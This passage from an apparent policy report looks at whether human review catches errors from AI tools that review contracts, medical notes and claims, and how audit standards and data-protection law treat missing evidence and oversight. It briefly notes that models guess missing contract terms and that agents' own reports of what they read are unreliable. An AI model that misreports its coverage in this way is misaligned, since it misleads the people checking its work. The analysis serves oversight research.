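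The test covered only ten contracts, and the models are now several generations old. The standard was uncertain because the senior lawyers agreed with one another less than the members of either other group did. The researchers chose models that could read a whole contract, because in early trials retrieval left gaps that made the answers worse. The results therefore don't show that a tool that reads only part of each contract can match a junior lawyer.

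A newer comparison comes from Harvey, another legal software company. *Contract Intelligence* (De la Roche, 2025) describes a benchmark of more than 4,000 answers about contracts, with 22 to 37 questions for each contract type. Harvey's product and the lawyers it hired had similar overall scores. Lawyers who used the product scored at least 5 percent higher than either the lawyers or the product alone.

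The lawyers and the models also made different mistakes. Lawyers made one-off slips, such as swapping the buyer and the seller or overlooking a phrase that changed a clause. The models erred more predictably when a side letter referred to terms in a main agreement that nobody had supplied. They tended to guess those terms, while the lawyers noted that the information was missing. This gives people an advantage when files are incomplete.

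Harvey published selected results about its own product, so the 5 percent gain needs independent confirmation. Its staff settled the cases where the lawyers and the software disagreed but checked only a sample of the cases where the two agreed. The benchmark may therefore miss some errors that both made, which adding a human reviewer would not fix.

### Whether people correct a machine's draft

Someone who checks a machine's answer, unlike someone who starts with the document, already has a suggestion of where to look and what to conclude. Researchers use the term "automation bias" for undue deference to such output.

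In a 2025 study, Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-written replies to patients and asked physicians to review the drafts. Fox and colleagues report that the physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of objective errors. At that rate, about 70 of every 100 errors would reach patients with a doctor's approval.

Other studies of medical documents show better results. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in health care, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. The type of error may explain much of the contrast, because speech recognition often produces a wrong word that looks odd on the page, whereas a language model's mistake usually reads smoothly. According to the review, omissions may be particularly hard to spot. This conflicts with the result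 from Biro and colleagues, but their one study of drafted messages can't settle the question for long notes or contracts.

*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an audit of 50 AI drafts that found one invented statement and six omissions. The invented statement recorded a splint and a dressing that the patient never received. Five of the six physicians who edited that draft removed the statement, but the least experienced left it in. One error is too few to estimate a reliable catch rate, but it shows that a reviewer's experience can matter.

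The omissions in that audit show why a low catch rate doesn't prove automation bias. For the six cases with omissions, the same physicians had also written 36 notes by hand, and 21 of those notes left out the same item as the software. The researchers think those items were unimportant. Physicians who leave an item out of their own notes may also not add it when they edit the software's draft, even if they aren't deferring to the software. To measure deference, a study has to compare the same task with and without the machine's answer.

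People don't accept everything AI writes for them. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) used audit logs to follow 75 health professionals in New York, who used 19.4 percent of the AI drafts. But they may have ignored a draft because it was unhelpful, without finding an error in it. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey that included 141 British family doctors who use AI to write notes, 44 percent said they found errors in 10 to 30 percent of the documentation. Such surveys can't measure how many errors the doctors missed.

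Doctors also have an advantage over most contract reviewers, because they were present at the consultation. In a separate audit, Fox and colleagues found that two of three commercial products had recorded a physical examination after a telephone call. The doctor who made the call can reject that statement from memory, while someone checking a supplier's agreement usually has to find the relevant page.

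More accurate software can make the remaining errors harder for a reviewer to catch. Grossman and Cormack cite research on visual search in which people missed targets far more often when the targets were rare. If the same is true of documents, a reviewer will catch a smaller share of the errors when one verdict in a hundred is wrong than when ten are. The total number of errors may still fall, but a catch rate measured on a poor tool will overstate the share of errors a reviewer catches with a good one.

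### Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim

Sometimes the human reviewer does not look at the evidence. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), ProPublica described PxDx, a system used by Cigna, a large American health insurer. The software compared the diagnosis on a claim with a list of tests and procedures the company accepted for that diagnosis. If the claim did not match the list, a company doctor signed the denial.

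According to ProPublica, doctors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said, "We literally click and submit." Internal records showed that the doctors rejected more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said PxDx speeds up payment for routine procedures by automatically approving claims with the correct codes. It also said the system uses simple sorting rather than AI, and doesn't deny anyone care because it runs after treatment. But the patient may still have to pay the bill if Cigna denies the claim.

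The 1.2-second average does not show how many denials were wrong, because a mismatch between codes can be a good reason to refuse payment. Fast review is not always poor either. During one phase of the Waterloo team's work, people judged about 50,000 documents at an average of three seconds each, and the team's final results were excellent. Those reviewers had each document on the screen, and TREC's organisers measured their accuracy. According to ProPublica, Cigna's doctors signed denials without the medical record in front of them, so they could not correct one that the record would have contradicted, and the software's conclusion was binding.

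### Green's objection to oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argues that requiring a human reviewer can make matters worse. These policies rely on people to notice when an algorithm is wrong and overrule it, but Green reviews evidence that people do this badly, both accepting wrong recommendations and overriding right ones.

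Green also argues that ineffective oversight does harm by making a flawed system look acceptable. An agency can answer criticism by pointing to the person overseeing the system, the seller can describe its product as only advisory, and front-line staff take the blame for errors they had little chance of catching. Before the public reviews a proposal, Green would require the agency to justify using the algorithm and provide evidence that its planned oversight works.

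The effect of an oversight rule depends largely on what would have happened without it. Suppose a tool makes 90 wrong decisions per 1,000 and reviewers catch 30, leaving 60, while staff working without the tool would make 50. If the agency would have used the tool anyway, the reviewers prevented 30 errors. If the agency won approval for the tool only by promising human review, the rule led to 10 more errors than staff would have made without the tool.

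One objection to Green's proposal is that some forms of oversight work, as the corrected speech-recognition notes suggest, but an agency with such evidence could present it under his proposal. A stronger objection is that his test is one-sided unless the existing process has to pass it too. Nobody required Verizon to show that 225 attorneys would choose the right documents, and the later review suggests that they missed most of them. An agency should therefore measure its staff working alone, the tool working alone and the two together.

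Some reasons for involving a person don't depend on accuracy, such as hearing objections and explaining the decision. These reasons count only if that person knows the file and has the power to change the result. Green's objection is most convincing where the reviewer has neither that knowledge nor that power.

### Four kinds of human review

"A human reviewed it" can describe four very different activities.

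| Kind of review | What the person examines | Errors it can find | Errors it usually leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing the verdict | The conclusion and perhaps a summary | Conclusions that are obviously absurd | Nearly all others |
| Checking the cited passages | The text that the tool quotes | Invented quotations, misread clauses and irrelevant passages | Exceptions elsewhere and anything the tool did not cite |
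| Reading the unread remainder | Pages and files that the tool did not receive | Errors from truncation, retrieval misses and skipped files | Clauses the tool received but misread |
| Independent full review | Everything supplied, before seeing the verdict | All of these, within the limits of the person's own recall | Problems in documents that nobody supplied, unless the reviewer asks for them |

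A signature adds evidence only if the signer already knows something about the case, as a doctor knows whether an examination took place. Otherwise it only records, or appears to record, who is responsible. For example, the NEH chairman's name went on termination notices that DOGE had sent. Naming a responsible person may have legal or practical value, but it does not make the verdict more likely to be right.

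Checking the cited passages is quick and often enough to confirm that a document contains something, but a claim that something is missing has no passage to check. A reviewer may read the ten passages that the search returned, agree that none mentions insurance, and approve a report that the document has no insurance clause, even though the clause is on page 260.

A person who reads the rest of a document after the tool needs a reliable record of what text the tool received, the questions to be answered, and the relevant clauses already found. Otherwise, someone who starts at page 171 may see "Schedule 2 is deleted" without realising that Schedule 2 contained the insurance terms.

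A reviewer who has seen the tool's answer may be influenced by it, so an independent review has to come first. Independent review is also slow. At the pace of the junior lawyers Martin and colleagues tested, about 900 contracts would take more than 800 hours.

In the earlier example of 1,000 agreements, 200 of them bad, a tool with 90 percent coverage and 60 percent recall cleared 892, including 92 bad ones. To compare the four kinds of review, suppose a person then reviews those 892, also with 60 percent recall, close to the manual reviewers' average at TREC. Assume also that the person's misses are unrelated to the tool's.

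| Review of the 892 cleared agreements | Pages read per agreement | Bad agreements found | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing the verdict | 0 | 0 | 10.3% |
| Checking the cited passages | 0, because a clean result cites none | 0 | 10.3% |
| Reading the unread remainder | 30 | 12 | 9.1% |
| Independent full review | 300 | 55 | 4.4% |

Reading only the text the tool did not receive finds few bad agreements here, because the tool had misread most of the clauses it missed. This approach would help much more if the tool had received only half of each agreement and so cleared 140 bad ones. Reading the other half would find 60 of them, while a full review would find 84 but take twice as long. A firm therefore needs to know why its tool makes errors before it decides what people should read.

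A buyer should also test whether its reviewers change anything. If they never overrule the tool, they might not be looking, or the tool might always be right. Planting known errors, as Biro and colleagues did, can show which explanation is correct. If a buyer slipped 50 false verdicts into its reviewers' normal work over a year and they approved 45, it would know that their review was adding little. The buyer would need to withdraw the planted verdicts before anyone acted on them.

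### A second machine pass

For text that the tool never received, a second machine pass should do as well as a person with the same recall, because any competent reader can correct the error given the missing pages. In the example above, the second pass would find the same 12 bad agreements in the unread tenth. Software is also far cheaper than a person, and it can record which pages it received. The firm should use that record to confirm coverage, since agents' reports of what they read are unreliable.

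A second pass over text the tool has already read is much less useful if it repeats the first, as in Fox and colleagues' repeated checks of medical notes. Changing the method, for example by checking each fact separately, is more promising.

A person can be a better second reader than another model, even with lower recall, because the person's mistakes are likely to differ from the tool's. In the example, the tool missed 72 clauses that were in the text it read. A second model that also missed nine tenths of them would find about seven, while a person working independently who caught only half would find 36. This advantage disappears if the person reads the tool's explanation first and adopts its view.

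Neither a person nor a model can review a side letter they haven't been given. A person may notice that the agreement refers to one and ask for it, just as the lawyers in Harvey's benchmark noticed missing terms. Software can identify some missing documents if it has a list of required ones, as suggested for the Erste trial, or is told to report every reference to a document it lacks. Someone still has to obtain the document, and an employee who knows the supplier may remember an agreement that none of the files mention.

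It would be sensible for software to read whatever the first pass left out and for people to check the passages behind adverse findings. People should also fully review a random sample of clean results, without seeing the verdicts, so the firm can estimate how many bad agreements it is still clearing. Whether people should then read the rest depends on the cost of reading and of a wrong result, as in the earlier rule for when to stop. A person should search the complete agreement before the firm sends a termination notice over a missing clause.

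## What auditing standards and law require when evidence is incomplete

Financial auditing standards contain explicit rules for reporting on a company's accounts when records are missing. Laws on automated decisions are newer and deal mainly with whether a person took part. Both show how institutions that must answer for their conclusions handle gaps in the evidence, although following the rules does not guarantee that a conclusion is accurate.

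### Qualified opinions and disclaimers

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes auditing standards that many countries adopt. Its *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)* (ISA 705) covers opinions that fall short of a clean approval. The type of opinion depends on how serious the known or possible errors are. An error is material if it could influence people who rely on the accounts. It is pervasive if it affects more than a few specific items, could represent a substantial proportion of the accounts, or concerns a disclosure that readers need to understand them.

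| | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor has evidence that the accounts are wrong | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor cannot get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

A qualified opinion approves the accounts except for a stated matter, an adverse opinion rejects them, and a disclaimer gives no opinion. Missing evidence can prevent approval, but it can't justify an adverse opinion. The Department of Veterans Affairs' contract tool had no equivalent of a disclaimer, and it flagged the ceiling-lift contract for cancellation after extracting nothing from it.

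An auditor who can't carry out one test may still give a clean opinion if another test supplies enough evidence. Otherwise, the report must explain why the evidence was unavailable. A qualified opinion must also refer to the "possible effects" of the gap, and the IAASB rejects softer wording such as "subject to" as unclear. If the company's managers withhold records, the auditor must ask them to stop and, in serious cases, must withdraw from the audit if possible. The Irish regulator's edition, *ISA (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)* (IAASA, 2026), keeps the same definition of "pervasive".

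### Thirty contracts that would not open

In an invented example, a buyer asks a reviewer whether its 100 supplier agreements include the required data-breach insurance. Thirty of the files won't open, and the agreements in the other 70 all comply. ISA 705 covers audits of financial statements, so it applies here only by analogy.

The reviewer would first look for other evidence, perhaps by asking the suppliers for signed copies. If that failed, the opinion would depend on what the 30 unread agreements cover. If they are with stationery suppliers that hold no customer data, the gap may be immaterial. If a few of the suppliers hold some customer data, the reviewer could approve the collection except for the possible effects of the unread agreements. If the 30 include the buyer's cloud host and payroll provider, the reviewer should give no opinion on the collection.

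Under ISA 705, an auditor who disclaims an opinion on the accounts as a whole generally can't approve individual items in the same report, because that would contradict the disclaimer. This part of the standard suits contracts less well, because a buyer deals with each supplier separately and would still benefit from a list of the 70 agreements that comply.

The reviewer can't treat those 70 files as a sample of the 100 either. ISA 530, published in Ireland as IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022), allows an auditor to draw conclusions about a whole population from a sample only if every item had a chance of selection. The 30 unreadable files had no chance of selection, and they may also differ from the rest, for example because they are old scans of a template that had no insurance clause.

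Now suppose instead that the 100 agreements are a random sample from 2,000. The reviewer could treat the unreadable files in three ways.

| Treatment of the 30 unreadable files | Failure rate in the sample | Upper limit from the rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0 of 70 | About 4% |
| Replace them with 30 readable agreements that comply | 0 of 100 | About 3% |
| Count them as failures, as ISA 530 requires | 30 of 100 | Not applicable |

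ISA 530 allows an auditor to replace a selected item only when the test doesn't apply to it, as with a properly cancelled cheque in a test of payment approvals. If a document is lost and no other test is possible, the auditor must count it as a failure. A buyer willing to tolerate a 5 percent failure rate could rely on the sample under either of the first two treatments, but not the third.

This is compatible with ISA 705, which doesn't let an auditor infer an error from missing evidence. Counting the 30 files as failures stops the reviewer from vouching for the other 1,900 agreements, but it doesn't establish that any of the 30 suppliers lacks insurance. A contract tool should likewise count an unread file as a failure when assessing the collection, but record the verdict on that supplier as "unknown".

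ISA 530 also covers documents that nobody supplied, because it requires the auditor to obtain evidence that the population is complete before sampling from it. A reviewer could compare the list of agreements with the buyer's payment records to find suppliers with no contract on file. If the failures found in the sample share a feature, such as coming from the same office, the auditor may extend the tests to every item with that feature.

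The standard distinguishes sampling risk from non-sampling risk. Sampling risk is the risk that a sample leads to a different conclusion than the whole population would. Non-sampling risk includes misinterpreting evidence. A larger sample reduces only sampling risk. In document review, this resembles the distinction between errors caused by unread text and errors on text that was read.

### Audit regulators on automated tools

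Audit firms also use automated tools, and the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates UK auditors, has found gaps in how they check them. Its *Thematic Review* (2025) found that none of the six largest firms formally measured how their tools affected audit quality. All six tested tools before use, but only two recorded a tool's limitations in the approval paperwork. Others said they covered limitations in training and guidance. The firms supplied this information in 2024, when their generative AI was mostly limited to aids such as chatbots, so their practice may have improved since.

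The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) warns that a limited context window can cause omissions, and that faulty search or character-recognition components can leave a system with incomplete information. It also warns that an auditor can misread the scope of a correct answer. In one example, a tool summarises any leases it finds in a set of contracts, and the auditor mistakes the result for a summary of the whole contracts.

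The guidance doesn't require a person to check every output. In one illustration, an imaginary firm uses a model to find revenue contracts with risky terms, such as refunds or contingent payments. Software scores each contract, and auditors test those above a threshold. The firm chooses a model that can take in entire contracts and tests the tool on a varied set, but its auditors don't check each score. In another illustration, a tool summarises board minutes, and the auditor must also read the minutes because the firm doubts that current models are consistent enough.

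The FRC gives a good reason for this flexibility, which is that a firm may tolerate a higher risk of faulty output if the audit as a whole becomes more reliable. However, its contract example has a weakness, because the model refers a contract to a person when it is unsure how to extract or assess a term, and in the truncation experiments Laya's confidence was no lower when the evidence was missing. The requirement to fit whole contracts into the window therefore protects better against unread text than the model's referrals do.

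People remain responsible however much of the work a tool does. The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) confirms that the human auditor is always accountable. City AM's *AI will not replace auditors’ judgment, says regulator chief* reports that Richard Moriarty, the FRC's chief executive, told a newspaper that the FRC's role is to regulate the people accountable for algorithms, not the algorithms themselves.

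International rules are moving more slowly. The IAASB's *Technology Quality Management Roundtables* (2026) reports that participants expected agents to do more work, with human oversight still essential. In August, the IAASB (2026) proposed stricter requirements for judging whether information is relevant and reliable enough to use as audit evidence, based on general principles rather than rules for particular technologies. Comments are due by 15 December 2026. The board is also writing guides to AI tools, the first of which came out in November, according to Grant Thornton Malta's *AI And Technology In Audit* (2026). The IAASB's *Technology and the Future of Audit and Assurance* schedules the guide on use and oversight for April or May 2027 and says that none of the guides will add requirements.

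Christina Ho, a member of the US audit oversight board, said that the board had fallen behind on technology and that firms needed clear guidance (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances*, 2025).

### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

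A company cannot always avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee sign a refusal based on a software score. The EU Court of Justice limited this approach in December 2023 in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA disclosed only general information and argued that its customers, the lenders, made the decisions.

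The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal. The judges were also concerned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have to seek an explanation from a lender that did not know how the score worked, while SCHUFA would owe her none.

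Under this judgment, the outcome depends on how much influence the score has, regardless of who signs the letter. The judge in the humanities grants case similarly noted that nobody could name a grant that was kept after ChatGPT answered "yes". But the GDPR protects only individuals, so a supplier company that loses a contract because a tool never read page 260 has no claim under Article 22, and neither do the corporate borrowers in the Erste trial.

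In November 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing Article 22, so that a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision instead.

### Meaningful human involvement

The UK has already relaxed its rules on automated decisions through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D in February 2026. A decision is now "solely" automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. Companies no longer need to meet one of the old exceptions to make most such decisions, although tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. They must tell the person about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest it.

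The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but it requires anyone applying the term to consider how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated assessment of personal characteristics. Ministers can add detail by regulation. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK data protection regulator, advises more specifically that reviewers should weigh the recommendation, have the authority and competence to reject it, and consider all the available input data along with other relevant factors. An employee who approves a list of refusals without reading it would fail that test, but one who carefully reads everything the tool received might pass, even if the tool received only half of the file.

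Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include those used to judge an individual's creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. Ordinary review of contracts between companies is not on the high-risk list.

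Article 14 was due to apply to these uses from 2 August 2026, but in 2026 the EU's legislators agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. On that timetable, a lender that scores loan applicants has about another year before Article 14 applies to its system.

### California's rule on denying treatment

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows health insurers to use AI when reviewing requests for treatment, but the software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or other qualified health professional may make that judgement, after considering the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history and the individual circumstances. A doctor who signed denials in batches without opening the files, as ProPublica described at Cigna, would appear to break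 this rule.

The section of California law that SB 1120 amended also covers missing information. If an insurer can't decide in time because it lacks necessary information it has requested, it must notify the patient and the provider in writing and specify what is missing. Similarly, an auditor who disclaims an opinion must explain why.

The law covers only insurers and health plans that California regulates, so it doesn't apply to the many large employers that pay for their staff's care themselves under federal rules.

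### Where the rules leave a gap

In another invented example, a man applying for a personal loan uploads 24 pages of bank statements. His salary appears on page 15, but the software passes only the first 12 pages to a model, which reports that he has no regular salary. A loan officer reads the same 12 pages, reaches the same conclusion and refuses the loan.

| Rule | Likely effect on the refusal |
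|---|---|
| ISA 705, by analogy | The officer could not conclude that there was no salary, and would have to obtain the other pages or give no opinion |
| GDPR Article 22 | It probably would not apply, because a person considered the evidence and decided |
| UK Articles 22A to 22D | Their safeguards probably would not apply, for the same reason |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The officer would need to be able to understand the system's limits and override it, but would not have to fetch the missing pages |

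Other provisions partly fill this gap. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and lets people have incomplete data completed, which would help the applicant if he knew that pages were missing. Under European regulators' guidelines on Article 22, a reviewer should consider all the relevant data, so the applicant could argue that the officer's involvement did not count. The AI Act will require organisations that control a high-risk system's input data to make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative. A court might or might not apply that requirement to missing pages in a single file.

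A company could build the auditors' approach into its own software. In *Policy-as-Skill*, Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026) describe compliance software in which each policy module lists the evidence it requires and returns "unknown" or calls for human review if any is missing. They tested it with a small Google model on 600 tasks based on invented or simplified policies.

The version that checked citations and kept a full record, without letting fixed rules override the model, saved every field needed to reconstruct its decisions. Only 53.8 percent of those decisions were right, compared with 45.3 percent for answering "needs review" every time. Its F1 score for choosing which cases to send to a person was 0.854, compared with 0.695 for a model with ordinary retrieval. Sending every case would have scored 0.860, because 453 of the 600 tasks required review. The design is a useful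 template for a missing-evidence rule, but the test doesn't show that it saves reviewers any work.

### The cost of mandatory review

One objection to requiring human review is that it adds cost and delay to every case, including those the software got right. Suppose clinicians spend ten minutes on each of 1,000 proposed denials and reverse 30. That takes about 167 hours, or about five and a half hours per reversal. The time may be well spent if the cases involve cancer treatment, but wasted if they involve £20 refunds. If reviewers rarely catch the software's errors, each correction takes even more reviewer time.

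SB 1120 limits the cost of human review by requiring a clinician only when the insurer would deny, delay or change care, so software can approve requests immediately. This works because a wrong approval costs the insurer money but doesn't deprive the patient of treatment. In contract compliance, however, wrong approvals are often the greater danger. The UK's approach is cheaper because people mostly have to request human review after the decision. But the loan applicant would have little reason to request it if the refusal letter did not mention the 12 missing pages.

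A rule that applies only when evidence is missing could cost less than reviewing everything. In the audit of 100 agreements, it would apply only to the 30 unreadable files, which software can identify without human judgement. However, waiting for documents would delay conclusions, and an insurer or lender could abuse the rule by repeatedly asking for more. A deadline and a written list of what is missing would make that harder.

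### An audit of German health insurers' websites

A staged review can also save work by limiting what each stage is allowed to establish. In *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites*, Möller (2026) used fixed rules and language models to examine 56,198 pages from 84 websites. The system looked for passages that might need medical, legal or editorial checking, such as outdated advice or an unclear promise of benefits. A model reviewed 18,215 pages in depth, and the system gave the other 37,983 lower priority. It produced 35,998 records of passages to check, each with limits on how people may use it.

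| Evidence | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Every page has a recorded status | The system processed the whole collection | It reviewed every page equally closely |
| Software found the quoted passage on the page, for 31,347 records | Those words are there | The passage is factually right or wrong |
| Two models gave the same label in 75.8% of 182 cases | The models are moderately consistent | Either model is correct |

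Möller allows a public claim about a page or an insurer only after a person has checked the quotation, its context, the official source where relevant, and the arguments against the claim. The system queued 21,452 records for this case-by-case review. At ten minutes each, the records would take about 3,600 hours to review, compared with 9,400 hours for all the pages.

The saving depends on leaving the lower-priority pages unchecked, though Möller does not treat them as free of problems. In a test of 300 of these pages, another model found that 100 might need review. The sample deliberately favoured pages likely to have problems, so the one-in-three rate does not apply to the rest. Möller did not compare the system's results with human judgements, so the study can't show how many flagged passages are wrong or how many errors remain in the lower-priority pages.
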